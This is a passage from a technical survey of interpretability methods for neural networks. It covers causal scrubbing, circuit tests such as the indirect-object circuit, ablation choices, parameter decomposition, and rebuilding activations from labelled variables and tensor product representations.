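2. Look at the nodes that feed directly into the output. For each one that the hypothesis names, draw a random input on which $I$ gives that node the same value as on the reference input.
3. Make the drawn input the new reference for that node and repeat step 2 for the nodes that feed into it, until reaching the network's inputs.
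4. For nodes that the hypothesis doesn't name, take activations from a random input.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, and average the loss (the error that training minimises) over many reference inputs.

The recovery score then uses this loss as its measure, with a baseline that destroys the relevant information.

Redwood Research illustrates the algorithm with a network that takes three numbers and outputs "true" if the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that node A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C, which also feeds into D, is irrelevant.

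Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), so the answer is "true". For D, the algorithm draws another input with the answer "true", say (8, 0, 4). On this input, A's check succeeds and B's fails. The algorithm therefore draws an input with a first number above 3 for A, say (4, 9, 1), an input with a second number of at most 3 for B, say (2, 1, 5), and any input for C. D now receives activations from three different inputs, none of which is the reference. If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs "true".

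Now suppose a researcher overlooks B and proposes that the network checks only the first number. The algorithm then feeds B a random input. Assume that the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and that the network is always right. In 60% of cases, the first number is above 3 and the random input doesn't affect the output. In the other 40%, the output depends on B, and a random second number gives the same result as the real one only 52% of the time. Accuracy therefore falls to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.52 ≈ 81%. Shuffling the network's answers among the inputs would still give 73%, because 84% of all answers are "true". The hypothesis therefore recovers about 29% of the gap in accuracy between the shuffled answers (73%) and the original network (100%).

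Saying that a component doesn't matter for a task usually means that its output contains no relevant information about the current input, not that the network could run without it. To test this claim, Redwood Research resamples activations instead of setting them to zero or to their average. Resampling keeps the activation's usual size and variation but breaks its connection to the current input.

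### The parenthesis checker

One test case was a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as "(()())" is. Redwood Research had already worked out an explanation by other means, and they tested three of its claims:

- **Claim 1:** Three attention heads supply everything that matters to the output. Two check that the string has equally many "(" and ")" and starts with "(", and the third checks that the nesting never goes wrong.
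- **Claim 2:** The two counting heads get their information from the position of the first parenthesis, where an earlier head has stored the proportion of "(" in the string.
- **Claim 3:** The nesting head gets its information from every position, each of which contains the result of a nesting check for that point in the string.

| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
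| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

More specific claims permit more swaps, so each added claim gives the hypothesis more chances to fail.

Refining the claims raised some scores. A first version of claim 1 left out the check that the string starts with "(", and it recovered 88%. The researchers couldn't tell from that score that anything was missing, and knew to look for the check only from their earlier work. They also adjusted the nesting check to match the slightly uneven way an early head spreads its attention, which raised the score for claims 1 and 3 from 77% to 84%.

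Another change produced the same gain, but only because the algorithm used less disruptive swaps. The researchers split the nesting head's input into several terms and let each term come from a different string. Some strings that pass the nesting check at a position still contain faint signs of imbalance there, and mixing terms from several strings removed these signs. The new hypothesis also permits swapping all the terms together, which would have given 77% again.

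Even the 72% looks worse in absolute terms, because the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57. This is hard to see from the recovery score because the score is measured against a very poor baseline. The network's predictions are extremely confident, so shuffling them produces many confident mistakes and a loss of 4.30.

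One experiment on this network came close to constructing an activation. The early head in claim 2 roughly averages one vector for each "(" and another for each ")". These vectors, $h_{\text{open}}$ and $h_{\text{close}}$, point in almost exactly opposite directions. If $p$ is the proportion of "(", the head's output should therefore be close to

$$\phi(p) = (2p - 1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}}}{2}.$$

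The researchers wrote the head's real output as $\phi(p)$ plus a remainder and took the remainder from an arbitrary string. The loss hardly changed, which supports the formula, but the test had little power. Keeping the head's whole output recovered 88%, and replacing it with its output on a random string still recovered 84%, so a wrong formula could have lowered recovery by only about four points.

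### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a small language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Induction heads help the model continue repeated text. For example, if "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", they help it predict "ley".

An attention head computes a query at the current token and compares it with a key at each earlier token. The better the match, the more of that token's value the head copies. In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head in the first layer writes each token's identity onto the token after it, so "ley" is marked as following "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head's query matches the marked key at "ley", and the head copies "ley". The induction head's queries and values should therefore depend only on the tokens themselves, and its keys only on the previous-token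 head.

Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores below are percentages of that 0.053 difference. The study scrubbed queries, keys and values separately and then together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head attending to the current or previous token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
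| Also lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Instead describes three of those heads by a simple rule, for queries only | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The standard account looks passable when its parts are tested one at a time, but poor when they are tested together. In every row, the joint score is within 1.5 points of the product of the other three scores (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36 in the first row). Errors in different parts of an explanation seem to compound here, so testing each part while the rest of the network runs normally overstates how good the explanation is.

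The last two rows show that a weaker explanation can score higher. Leaving four heads untouched gives 91% but doesn't explain what those heads do. Under the final hypothesis, three of them behave as if they attended only to the current token. In practice they attend to every earlier copy of that token, which has the same effect in the first layer because the copies all have the same starting vector. To test the rule, the researchers computed what each head would output if it followed the rule exactly, then took the difference between that and the head's real output from another text. This recovered five points less, but the hypothesis was more specific.

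### What the scores mean

Buck Shlegeris, who worked on causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, later said his biggest regret about the project was thinking he knew how to interpret its scores. The score estimates how well the network would do if the only input correlations it used were those specified in the hypothesis. Shlegeris would have taken a score of 95% as a sign that an explanation was basically correct, but at 50% he couldn't tell whether it was mostly right with some small factors missing or too incomplete to be useful. He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with something else, such as finding inputs that fool the network.

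Shlegeris wrote that these results led the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. He also wrote that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy.

### What scrubbing and causal abstraction each reject

Causal scrubbing resembles the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues, but each method can reject hypotheses that the other accepts.

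Scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged, and it never compares the network's output with the proposed graph's. It therefore gives a perfect score to an empty hypothesis in which every node stores and passes on all the information it receives. Under this hypothesis no two different inputs are interchangeable, so scrubbing has nothing to swap. Interchange interventions reject the hypothesis because its graph never computes an answer for the network to match. Even with a serious hypothesis, a small dataset may contain no other input that shares a proposed value, and then scrubbing can't test the claim about that value.

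Scrubbing also compares average losses, which lets errors cancel. Suppose node A in the three-number example actually checks whether the first number is above 4. The network then wrongly answers "false" when the first number is 4 and the second is at most 3, which happens on 4% of inputs. Scrubbing under the original hypothesis moves these errors to other inputs but leaves their frequency at 4%, so the hypothesis still scores 100%. An interchange test that swaps A's activation between random pairs of inputs would count the 4% of cases where the resulting answer contradicts the algorithm.

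Causal scrubbing can test which route information takes through a network. Suppose an early head feeds two later heads but, under the hypothesis, matters to only one of them. Scrubbing gives each later head its own copy of the early head's output, so it can keep one copy and resample the other. An ordinary interchange intervention sets the early head's output to a single value that both later heads receive, so it can't test the two routes separately. Separating the routes takes more computation, since their number can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

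### The indirect-object circuit

Many explanations don't say what each component computes, only which components matter. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly carries out a behaviour. The best-known example is the one that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small. It contains 26 attention heads, which work roughly as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has appeared before. Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the same thing by another route.
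2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads pick up this information and steer later heads away from "John" (S stands for subject).
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes backup name movers, which take over when the main ones are missing, and negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole network, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference after mean-ablating every component outside $C$.

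- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the network, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the network react alike to damage, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every component $v$ in the circuit has a role, so for some subset $K$ of the others, removing $v$ as well makes a large difference: $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

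Faithfulness isn't enough, for example, when a network has two heads that can each supply the answer alone. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing that head stops the circuit from producing the answer, while the full network can still use the other head. If the circuit includes both heads, removing either one changes nothing, so each might look superfluous. Both still meet the minimality criterion, because each becomes essential once the other is removed. In practice, researchers can check only a sample of the subsets of a circuit's heads, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

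### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The circuit keeps 87% of the original logit difference when everything outside it is mean-ablated. Alexandre Variengien, who helped find the circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing. He allowed the MLPs on every path, since the original work hadn't studied them, and resampled all other paths outside the circuit from sentences with the same template but different names. The logit difference fell to 1.85, or 50% of the original. When he also restricted which paths through the MLPs could carry information, it fell to 0.83, or 22%. The standard deviation across 100 sentences was 2.13, which gives a standard error of about 0.2.

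Variengien gives two reasons for the gap. Resampling does more damage here than mean ablation, and scrubbing selects paths instead of whole components. In the original test, a name mover could receive the correct output of an induction head through any path, including paths missing from the circuit diagram. He concludes that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter and have no short description.

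An invented example shows how the type of ablation can make such a difference. Suppose one head adds 2.0 to the average logit difference of 3.56 by copying "Mary". Replacing its output with an average over many names removes this contribution and leaves 1.56. Replacing it with the head's output from a sentence in which Mary is the giver, where the head copies "John", lowers the logit difference to −0.44, which favors the wrong answer. A test of sufficiency replaces the components outside the circuit, so mean ablation largely removes the support for wrong answers that the circuit would otherwise have to overcome.

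Even a component's average output can be a value that later components handle badly. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) instead replace the output with the constant that minimizes the network's loss. They found that this was better than earlier methods at identifying the components relevant to factual recall. Reports of a circuit's score therefore need to state the type of ablation, the data that supplied the replacement values, and whether the test removed components or paths.

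*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses statistical tests, rather than informal judgements of what counts as a good score, to assess whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. The study applied these tests to six published circuits, including synthetic ones that researchers had built into a model by hand. A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test. Two circuits were sufficient but larger than necessary, since removing 20% of their connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

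### A circuit that works too well

In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested a circuit in ESM2-8M, an 8-million-parameter protein language model that predicts hidden amino acids in a sequence. Nearly all proteins start out with the amino acid methionine, and when the first position is hidden, the model usually predicts methionine, even for sequences that begin with a different amino acid.

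The researchers traced this to an attention head in the last layer that reads a signal stored at the start-of-sequence marker. They then set everything outside the proposed circuit to zero. With only the first and last attention layers active, the model never predicted methionine. Restoring three early MLPs at the start marker, with attention kept only at the hidden position, raised the rate to 80.4%. An earlier test had made these MLPs look unnecessary because it zeroed components only at the hidden position, so the full network was still processing the start marker. The choice of positions to ablate can therefore change which components appear to belong to the circuit.

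When the researchers hid amino acids in the middle of a sequence, an isolated minimal circuit wrongly predicted methionine 41% of the time, while the full model never did. In the full model, other components favour different amino acids at those positions and outweigh the methionine signal. Testing only the first position would have missed this error, because the circuit predicts methionine there even more strongly than the full model does. Sufficiency tests should therefore include inputs where the behaviour ought to be absent.

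### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Attention heads and MLPs are convenient units, but a single one may do several jobs, and one job may involve several of them. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, at the interpretability company Goodfire, let an algorithm find the units by splitting the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a remainder that training keeps small:

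$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each part reads one direction of the incoming activation ($V_c$) and writes one direction of the outgoing one ($U_c$). A second network estimates how much each part matters at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The test leaves important parts in place and scales the others down. Apart from the remainder, the altered matrix is

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad g_c \leq m_c \leq 1.$$

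A part with $g_c = 1$ has to stay, while one with $g_c = 0$ may stay, shrink by any amount, or disappear. The output should remain the same for every permitted combination.

This test is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together. Suppose two parts add +5 and −5 to the same logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so they look irrelevant, but removing either one alone moves it by 5. An extreme case is a decomposition with a separate part for each training input, where each part produces the right output for its input when no other part is active. This decomposition would pass the lenient test perfectly but reveal nothing about the network. It fails the strict test because the parts made for other inputs interfere when they are left active. Nobody can try every combination, so Braun and colleagues train the decomposition on random combinations and on adversarial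 ones, found by an optimiser to do as much damage as possible. Redwood Research had proposed a similar remedy for causal scrubbing, in which an adversary makes a hypothesis more specific wherever that hurts its score most.

VPD split a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into about 10,000 parts, of which 205 matter on average at any one token. The original model's loss is 2.71, and keeping only parts with an importance above zero raises it to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the increase is more significant than it looks. With randomly chosen reductions, the loss is 2.84.

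Adversarial reductions change the model's predictions far more. Braun and colleagues measure this change as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. It was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 optimisation steps, 3.84 with 80 and 40.2 with 320. The predictions therefore depend heavily on some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts.

The method can also search for the parts behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for a small set of parts that would preserve this prediction, once with adversarial testing during the search and once without. The table shows the probability of "her" for each of three ways of treating the remaining parts.

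| Parts kept | All others removed | Others reduced at random | Others reduced adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, found without adversarial testing | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, found with adversarial testing | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts have a simple interpretation. Four carry the information that a princess is female from one token to the next, and two encode that a pronoun often follows "lost". By the usual standard of sufficiency, they do better than the whole model. But like the isolated methionine circuit, they succeed partly because the parts that compete with them have been removed, and they can't suppress those competing parts when some are restored. Braun and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the research on circuits, since most of it removes everything outside the circuit at once.

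A second prompt, "< u , v", shows a failure of completeness in the sense that Wang and colleagues defined. The full model closes the bracket with probability 0.547, and removing the relevant output parts of its second attention layer at "v" cuts this to 0.015. When the researchers ran only the 158 parts they had identified for this prediction, removing the same attention parts left the probability at almost 1, so the isolated circuit did not depend on parts that the full model depends on. With adversarial reductions, the probability after this removal fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

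It is still unclear how much adversarial pressure a good explanation should withstand. Every network contains some random interference between parts that have nothing to do with the current input, and a strong enough adversary can combine these small effects into a large one. Braun and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which demanding complete robustness would rule out a decomposition that seems correct. They suggest asking for robustness only to ablations that researchers would realistically perform on inputs they care about. A decomposition that meets this standard could still fail when someone uses it to make a different kind of edit.

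## Rebuilding activations from labelled variables

A circuit test removes parts of a network and lets the rest compute as usual. If researchers know which variables an activation encodes, they can go further and build the activation from the variables' values. The simplest way is to give each value of each variable its own vector, then add the vectors that apply to a given input.

### One vector for each label

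Makelov and colleagues did this for the Mary and John sentences, with the three variables from the running example: the indirect object (IO), the subject (S) and the order of their names (Pos). The constructed activation for a sentence $p$ is

$$\hat{a}(p) = \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}(p)} + u_{\text{S}(p)} + u_{\text{Pos}(p)},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over all sentences. Each of the other vectors is a conditional mean minus the overall mean. For example,

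$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\left[a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}\right] - \bar{a}.$$

The result looks like an SAE reconstruction with three active latents, except that the sentence's labels determine which vectors to add, and each vector always has the same strength.

Here is an invented example in two dimensions.

| Sentences averaged | Average activation | Difference from overall mean |
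|---|---|---|
| All | (2.0, 1.0) | |
| Indirect object is Mary | (3.0, 1.5) | (1.0, 0.5) |
| Indirect object is Alice | (1.2, 1.8) | (−0.8, 0.8) |
| Subject is John | (2.0, 0.4) | (0.0, −0.6) |
| Indirect object comes first | (1.8, 1.3) | (−0.2, 0.3) |

For the original sentence, in which Mary comes first, the constructed activation is (2.0, 1.0) + (1.0, 0.5) + (0.0, −0.6) + (−0.2, 0.3) = (2.8, 1.2). If the real activation is (2.9, 1.1), the error term is (0.1, −0.1).

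To change Mary to Alice, the researcher subtracts Mary's vector from the real activation and adds Alice's: (2.9, 1.1) − (1.0, 0.5) + (−0.8, 0.8) = (1.1, 1.4). Building the activation for the Alice sentence from its labels alone would give (1.0, 1.5). The two results differ by the error term, which the edit keeps, so an edit tests less than a full construction does.

Conditional means work here because the three variables are independent, so averaging over Mary's sentences cancels the effects of the subject and the order. Suppose instead that Mary came first in 90% of her sentences, and that the order vectors were $v$ for "first" and $-v$ for "second". Mary's average would include $0.9v - 0.1v = 0.8v$, so the rebuilt activation for a sentence in which she comes first would contain about $1.8v$ instead of $v$. Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares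 when the variables are not independent.

Including an irrelevant variable does little harm. If a linear classifier can't detect a variable in the activation at all, the mean activation for each value of the variable equals the overall mean, and the vectors for those values are zero given enough data.

### Testing the constructed activations

Makelov and colleagues computed the vectors from 20,000 sentences and tested them on another 5,000. They replaced the activations of several attention heads at once, grouping heads that do the same job in the circuit Wang and colleagues had found.

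Their sufficiency score is the share of the original logit difference, about 3.3 on these sentences, that survives the replacement. Their necessity score compares inserting the mean plus the error term with mean ablation. With $m$ for the average logit difference, it is

$$1 - \frac{\left|m_{\text{mean + error}} - m_{\text{mean}}\right|}{\left|m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{mean}}\right|}.$$

Suppose mean ablation lowers the logit difference from 3.3 to 1.8, but inserting the mean plus the error term lowers it only to 2.1. The necessity score is then 1 − 0.3/1.5 = 0.8, because the error term restores a fifth of the 1.5 lost under mean ablation. Makelov and colleagues found that their reconstructions were both sufficient and necessary for the task.

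They measured edit accuracy, the share of edits after which the model predicts the same next token as it does with the real activation from the changed sentence. That token is a fairer target than "Alice" because a change at some locations shouldn't affect the answer. An edit that does nothing can therefore score well at those locations, so edit accuracy needs to be compared with a no-edit baseline.

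One experiment edited the starting year in sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17" by swapping two sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. The model's prediction after this edit matched its prediction after a real patch 90% of the time, compared with 38% for a baseline with no edit.

A third task used a model with 33 million parameters trained on children's stories. Each prompt described a child who loved one kind of animal and one sport, then ended with "really loved both". When the researchers patched in the recorded activation from a story with a different animal, the new animal had the highest logit of the six animals in 77.1% of cases, and an edit with conditional means did so in 73%. The correct sport still ranked first among the sports in 82.8% of cases, compared with 85.5% without an edit, so changing the animal had little effect on the sport prediction.

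Labelled parts can also show how a component uses its input. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. If each is a sum of labelled vectors, the score is a sum of dot products between those vectors, and the researcher can see which pairs matter. Patching whole activations could not separate these contributions. For most pairs, the product was close to zero. In one name-mover head in layer 10, the subject's name in the query lowered attention to the first "John", as expected from the circuit. But the indirect object's name in the query also lowered attention to "Mary", so the head relied on the order of the names to tell them apart. The two name movers in layer 9 showed no such effect.

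### Comparing sparse autoencoders with labelled vectors

Makelov and colleagues built the labelled vectors mainly as a benchmark for SAEs, since nobody knows the true parts of a real activation. They trained some SAEs on activations from the Mary and John sentences ("task SAEs") and others on activations from general web text. Standard task SAEs did well on sufficiency and necessity, but the general ones did not. The researchers attribute this gap to the difference in training data.

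Editing with an SAE is harder because its latents are unlabelled and several may represent one name. The researchers therefore searched for a few latents to remove and add that would bring the activation as close as possible to the one recorded from the changed sentence. With a limit of two changes, standard task SAEs did markedly worse than labelled vectors. Two newer kinds were competitive: gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and especially top-k SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. In a May 2024 version of the study, Makelov and colleagues had concluded that both task and general SAEs fell short of labelled vectors, so the choice of architecture made a large difference. Standard general SAEs did even worse at editing than standard task SAEs.

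The search takes the added latents and their strengths from the changed sentence's real activation, so these edits depend on recorded activations, as SAE reconstructions generally do, whereas the labelled edits need only the two names.

An edit can also change too much. In an extreme case, an SAE could have a separate latent for each combination of two names and their order, or about 100,000 latents. Swapping one latent for another would then make any edit perfectly by overwriting the whole activation, even though the SAE had not separated the names from each other or from their order. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

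The comparison also showed that an SAE can miss a variable that matters to the output because another variable in the same activation is slightly larger. The queries of the layer-10 name mover contain both names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet across many settings, task SAEs had a reasonably good match for up to 85% of the indirect objects' names but at most 10% of the subjects'. A match here means a score of at least 0.5 on a measure that combines how rarely a latent is active on other names with how rarely it misses its own. The subject vectors are slightly shorter than the indirect-object vectors, and when the researchers shrank the indirect-object vectors inside the activations, the SAEs found more of the subjects' names.

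### Binding contents to positions

In the sum above, "Mary as indirect object" and "Mary as subject" have separate vectors that need not be related. This is manageable for two names, but listing a vector for every possible word in every position of a sentence would make a very long list. Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed around 1990, build these vectors from two shorter lists. One has a vector for each filler (the content, such as "Mary"), and the other has a vector for each role (the position, such as "subject").

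*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) illustrates the idea with the sequence 2, 1, 7. Suppose the fillers are $f_2 = (1, 0)$, $f_1 = (0, 1)$ and $f_7 = (1, 1)$. Their sum is (2, 2). The sequence 2, 7, 1 has the same sum, so simply adding the fillers loses the order.

Binding keeps the order by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role, which produces a matrix $f r^\top$. With the roles (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for the three positions, the sums of the bound pairs are

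$$2, 1, 7 \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 2, 7, 1 \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column is now the filler at one position. Roles can be more complicated than this, as long as they are linearly independent. Each role then has a vector $u_j$ whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with the others. Multiplying the matrix by $u_j$ recovers the filler at position $j$.

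A network has no reason to lay out its activations as such a matrix, so the constructed activation also includes a learned linear map $W$ and a constant $b$:

$$\hat{a} = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b,$$

where vec writes the matrix as one long vector. The researcher specifies which filler and role each part of the input has. Training then adjusts the fillers, the roles, $W$ and $b$ to bring $\hat{a}$ close to the network's real activations.

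### Substitution tests on small networks

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested this formula on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. An encoder compressed up to six digits into one vector, from which a decoder produced the output. They fitted the formula to the encoder's vectors, then replaced the encoder with it and left the decoder unchanged. Substitution accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the decoder then produces the correct output. The test is demanding because the decoder gets no other information about the input.

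The table shows substitution accuracy for several tasks and ways of defining a digit's position. "Both ends" labels a digit by its distances from the start and the end, and "none" gives every digit the same role.

| Task | From the left | From the right | Both ends | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the digits | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse them | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Alternate between the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
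| Sort them | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The low scores show that the formula can fail. The differences between tasks also make sense, because copying depends mostly on position from the left and reversing on position from the right, while sorting doesn't require the original order. The "both ends" roles contain the information in the other schemes, so they can also fit a network that counts only from the left. Their high scores therefore don't show that every network tracks both positions.

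The formula did not fit every network. No scheme worked well for encoders and decoders that read in both directions, though these networks also solved the copying task only 83% of the time. For four models that encode English sentences, a scheme that ignored word order fit nearly as well as any other. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the models' training tasks may have required little information about sentence structure.

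When none of the obvious role schemes fits, a second network can learn the roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues did this in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) for a network that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. The original network was right 98.5% of the time, but hand-written schemes reached a substitution accuracy of at most 44%. The second network, which learned to assign up to 50 roles, reached 94.8%, though it could blend roles, which gave it extra freedom to fit. It still reached 92.4% when restricted to one role per word.

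The learned roles came without explanations, so the researchers worked out rules for predicting them. These rules matched the assigned roles on 98.7% of test commands. For example, one role applied only to the word "and", and another appeared only in commands containing "after". The researchers then edited single words by subtracting one bound pair and adding another. Replacing "opposite" with "around" produced the corresponding actions, and accuracy stayed high after several edits in a row.

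Zhang and McCoy repeated the substitution test on six small recurrent networks that each copied or reversed sequences of six symbols. Average substitution accuracy was 99.97%. The average $R^2$, the fraction of variance in the real activations that the reconstructions explained, was 0.9385. For one reversing network, $R^2$ was only 0.83, yet every output was correct, so the decoder could do this task without the missing 17% of the variance.

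These scores are strong evidence that each position contributes its own term to the sum, but weaker evidence for binding. The filler and role vectors had 64 dimensions each, while there were only about 20 symbols and nine roles. All the bound pairs can therefore be linearly independent, which lets $W$ map each pair to any vector. The fitted formula could then be just a table with an unrelated vector for every combination of symbol and position.

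A better test of binding leaves some combinations out of the fit. If the network represents "C" in a related way at every position, a formula fitted without examples of "C" in third place should still predict its vector there. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ran this test on a range of networks. They compared the results with the highest accuracy possible without any information about the missing combinations. With three letters in unfamiliar positions, this baseline is 1 in 6, because the other letters can be placed correctly and the remaining three can be ordered in six ways. Nearly all the networks beat the baseline when several combinations were unfamiliar. The exceptions were a transformer that alternated between the ends of a list and a large language model doing arithmetic.

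### From small networks to language models

The activation at a sentence's final period often contains much of what came before, though language models don't compress a sentence into one vector. Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef.", with 77 occupations and five verbs, and bound each word to its role as subject, verb or object. $R^2$ ranged from 0.64 to 0.74 in the last layer of three language models, and from 0.90 to 0.94 in three models trained specifically to represent whole texts as vectors. The labels therefore leave 26% to 36% of the variance at the period unexplained in the language models, even though the sentences differ in only three words.

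They then tested whether the formula could replace a second run in an activation patching experiment. The model had to complete "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the other prompt had "actor" in place of "linguist". To get the activation for one prompt from the other, they changed only the subject:

$$\hat{h}_{\text{actor}} = h_{\text{linguist}} - W\,\text{vec}\left((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}})\, r_{\text{subject}}^\top\right).$$

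The researchers repeated the patching experiment with rebuilt activations at every layer and token position and compared the recovery scores with those from ordinary patching. In OLMo-2-13B, an open language model, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9998 and an average absolute difference of 0.00098. The other two models gave similar results.

Some of this agreement is automatic, because patching has a strong effect mainly at the subject in early layers and at the last token in later ones, and the scores agree wherever neither patch has an effect. Still, even if the whole discrepancy in OLMo fell on one of the 14 token positions, the average difference there would be only about 0.014.

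The main limitation is that these patches, like the edit from Mary to Alice, start from a recorded activation and keep whatever the formula fails to explain. The match in the patching experiment can therefore be almost perfect even though $R^2$ is 0.64 at the period. The experiment supports the claim that changing the subject adds a predictable difference, but it doesn't show that the formula could supply the rest of the activation.

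In 2026, McCoy and colleagues constructed a larger share of the activations in GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They replaced the activations of the input tokens at every layer and left only the fixed text, such as instructions, unchanged. The six tasks covered arithmetic, logic, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting English sentences. In the best formula, each token's activation contains that token and all earlier ones, with a role for each pair of positions. With these constructed activations, the model's accuracy, averaged over repeated fits, was at most 2.36 percentage points below normal. Because they replaced the whole variable part of the input, the model couldn't recover information missing from the constructed activations from another token or layer.

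The researchers also made 31 kinds of edits to the real activations, with an average accuracy of 90.3%. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", for instance, they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model responded as if the economists were polite. When the researchers changed only the edited word's own activations, edits to its identity worked almost as well, but edits to its position worked much less well. This suggests that information about structure is spread over many tokens.

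However, the formula relied on a program written for each task to label every token's role, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x". GPT-OSS has to work out these roles from the text. The result supports a claim about what the activations contain, and McCoy and colleagues say they are not explaining how the model produces them.

The same kind of help can make a constructed activation work better than the real one. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct sentences from the activation at the period. For complex sentences and GPT-OSS's middle layer, it reconstructed 71% exactly from the real activations and 96% from the constructed ones. They argue that the model has an imperfect version of the structure and that the formula removes the noise. This is plausible, since the decoder learned only from real activations. But the formula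 also starts from the exact words and positions, so it can restore information that the real activation has partly lost. A higher score doesn't mean the constructed activation is a more faithful copy.

### What templates and chosen variables leave untested

In all of these experiments, whatever the inputs have in common goes into the overall mean or the constant $b$. Zhang and McCoy left "the", "will" and the period out of their formula because these never change. The mean in Makelov and colleagues' formula contains everything that leads the model to predict a name. The researchers recorded or fitted these vectors without explaining them, and the tests can't show how the model represents grammar or recognises the task.

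Templates also make it clear which variables exist. Makelov and colleagues could choose their three because earlier work had identified the circuit, and they describe the choice as crucial. They also tried variables that combined each name with its position, which allows "Mary" to have different vectors in first and second place, but the resulting vectors were close to those from the simpler description. This favours the simpler description on these sentences, but the comparison covers only alternatives the researchers thought of. In ordinary text, nobody has a complete list of the relevant variables, and variables that are independent in a template are often correlated.

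Both methods also learn a separate vector for every value, even when the values have a natural order. In the arithmetic task, the formula has no rule that puts 7 between 6 and 8, so it can't construct the activation for a number that was missing from the data used to fit it. If a network places numbers along a curve, a table of vectors can reproduce the points without describing the curve.

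## Rebuilding activations from a fitted geometric formula

A formula can supply activations that are missing from a table of recorded vectors. For example, if a researcher knows the equation of the curve along which a network places numbers, they can calculate the activation for 57, patch it in, and see whether the network treats it as 57.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested such a formula on three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to add two numbers from 0 to 99, each of which is a single token. Most of the results come from GPT-J, which gets 80.5% of the sums right.

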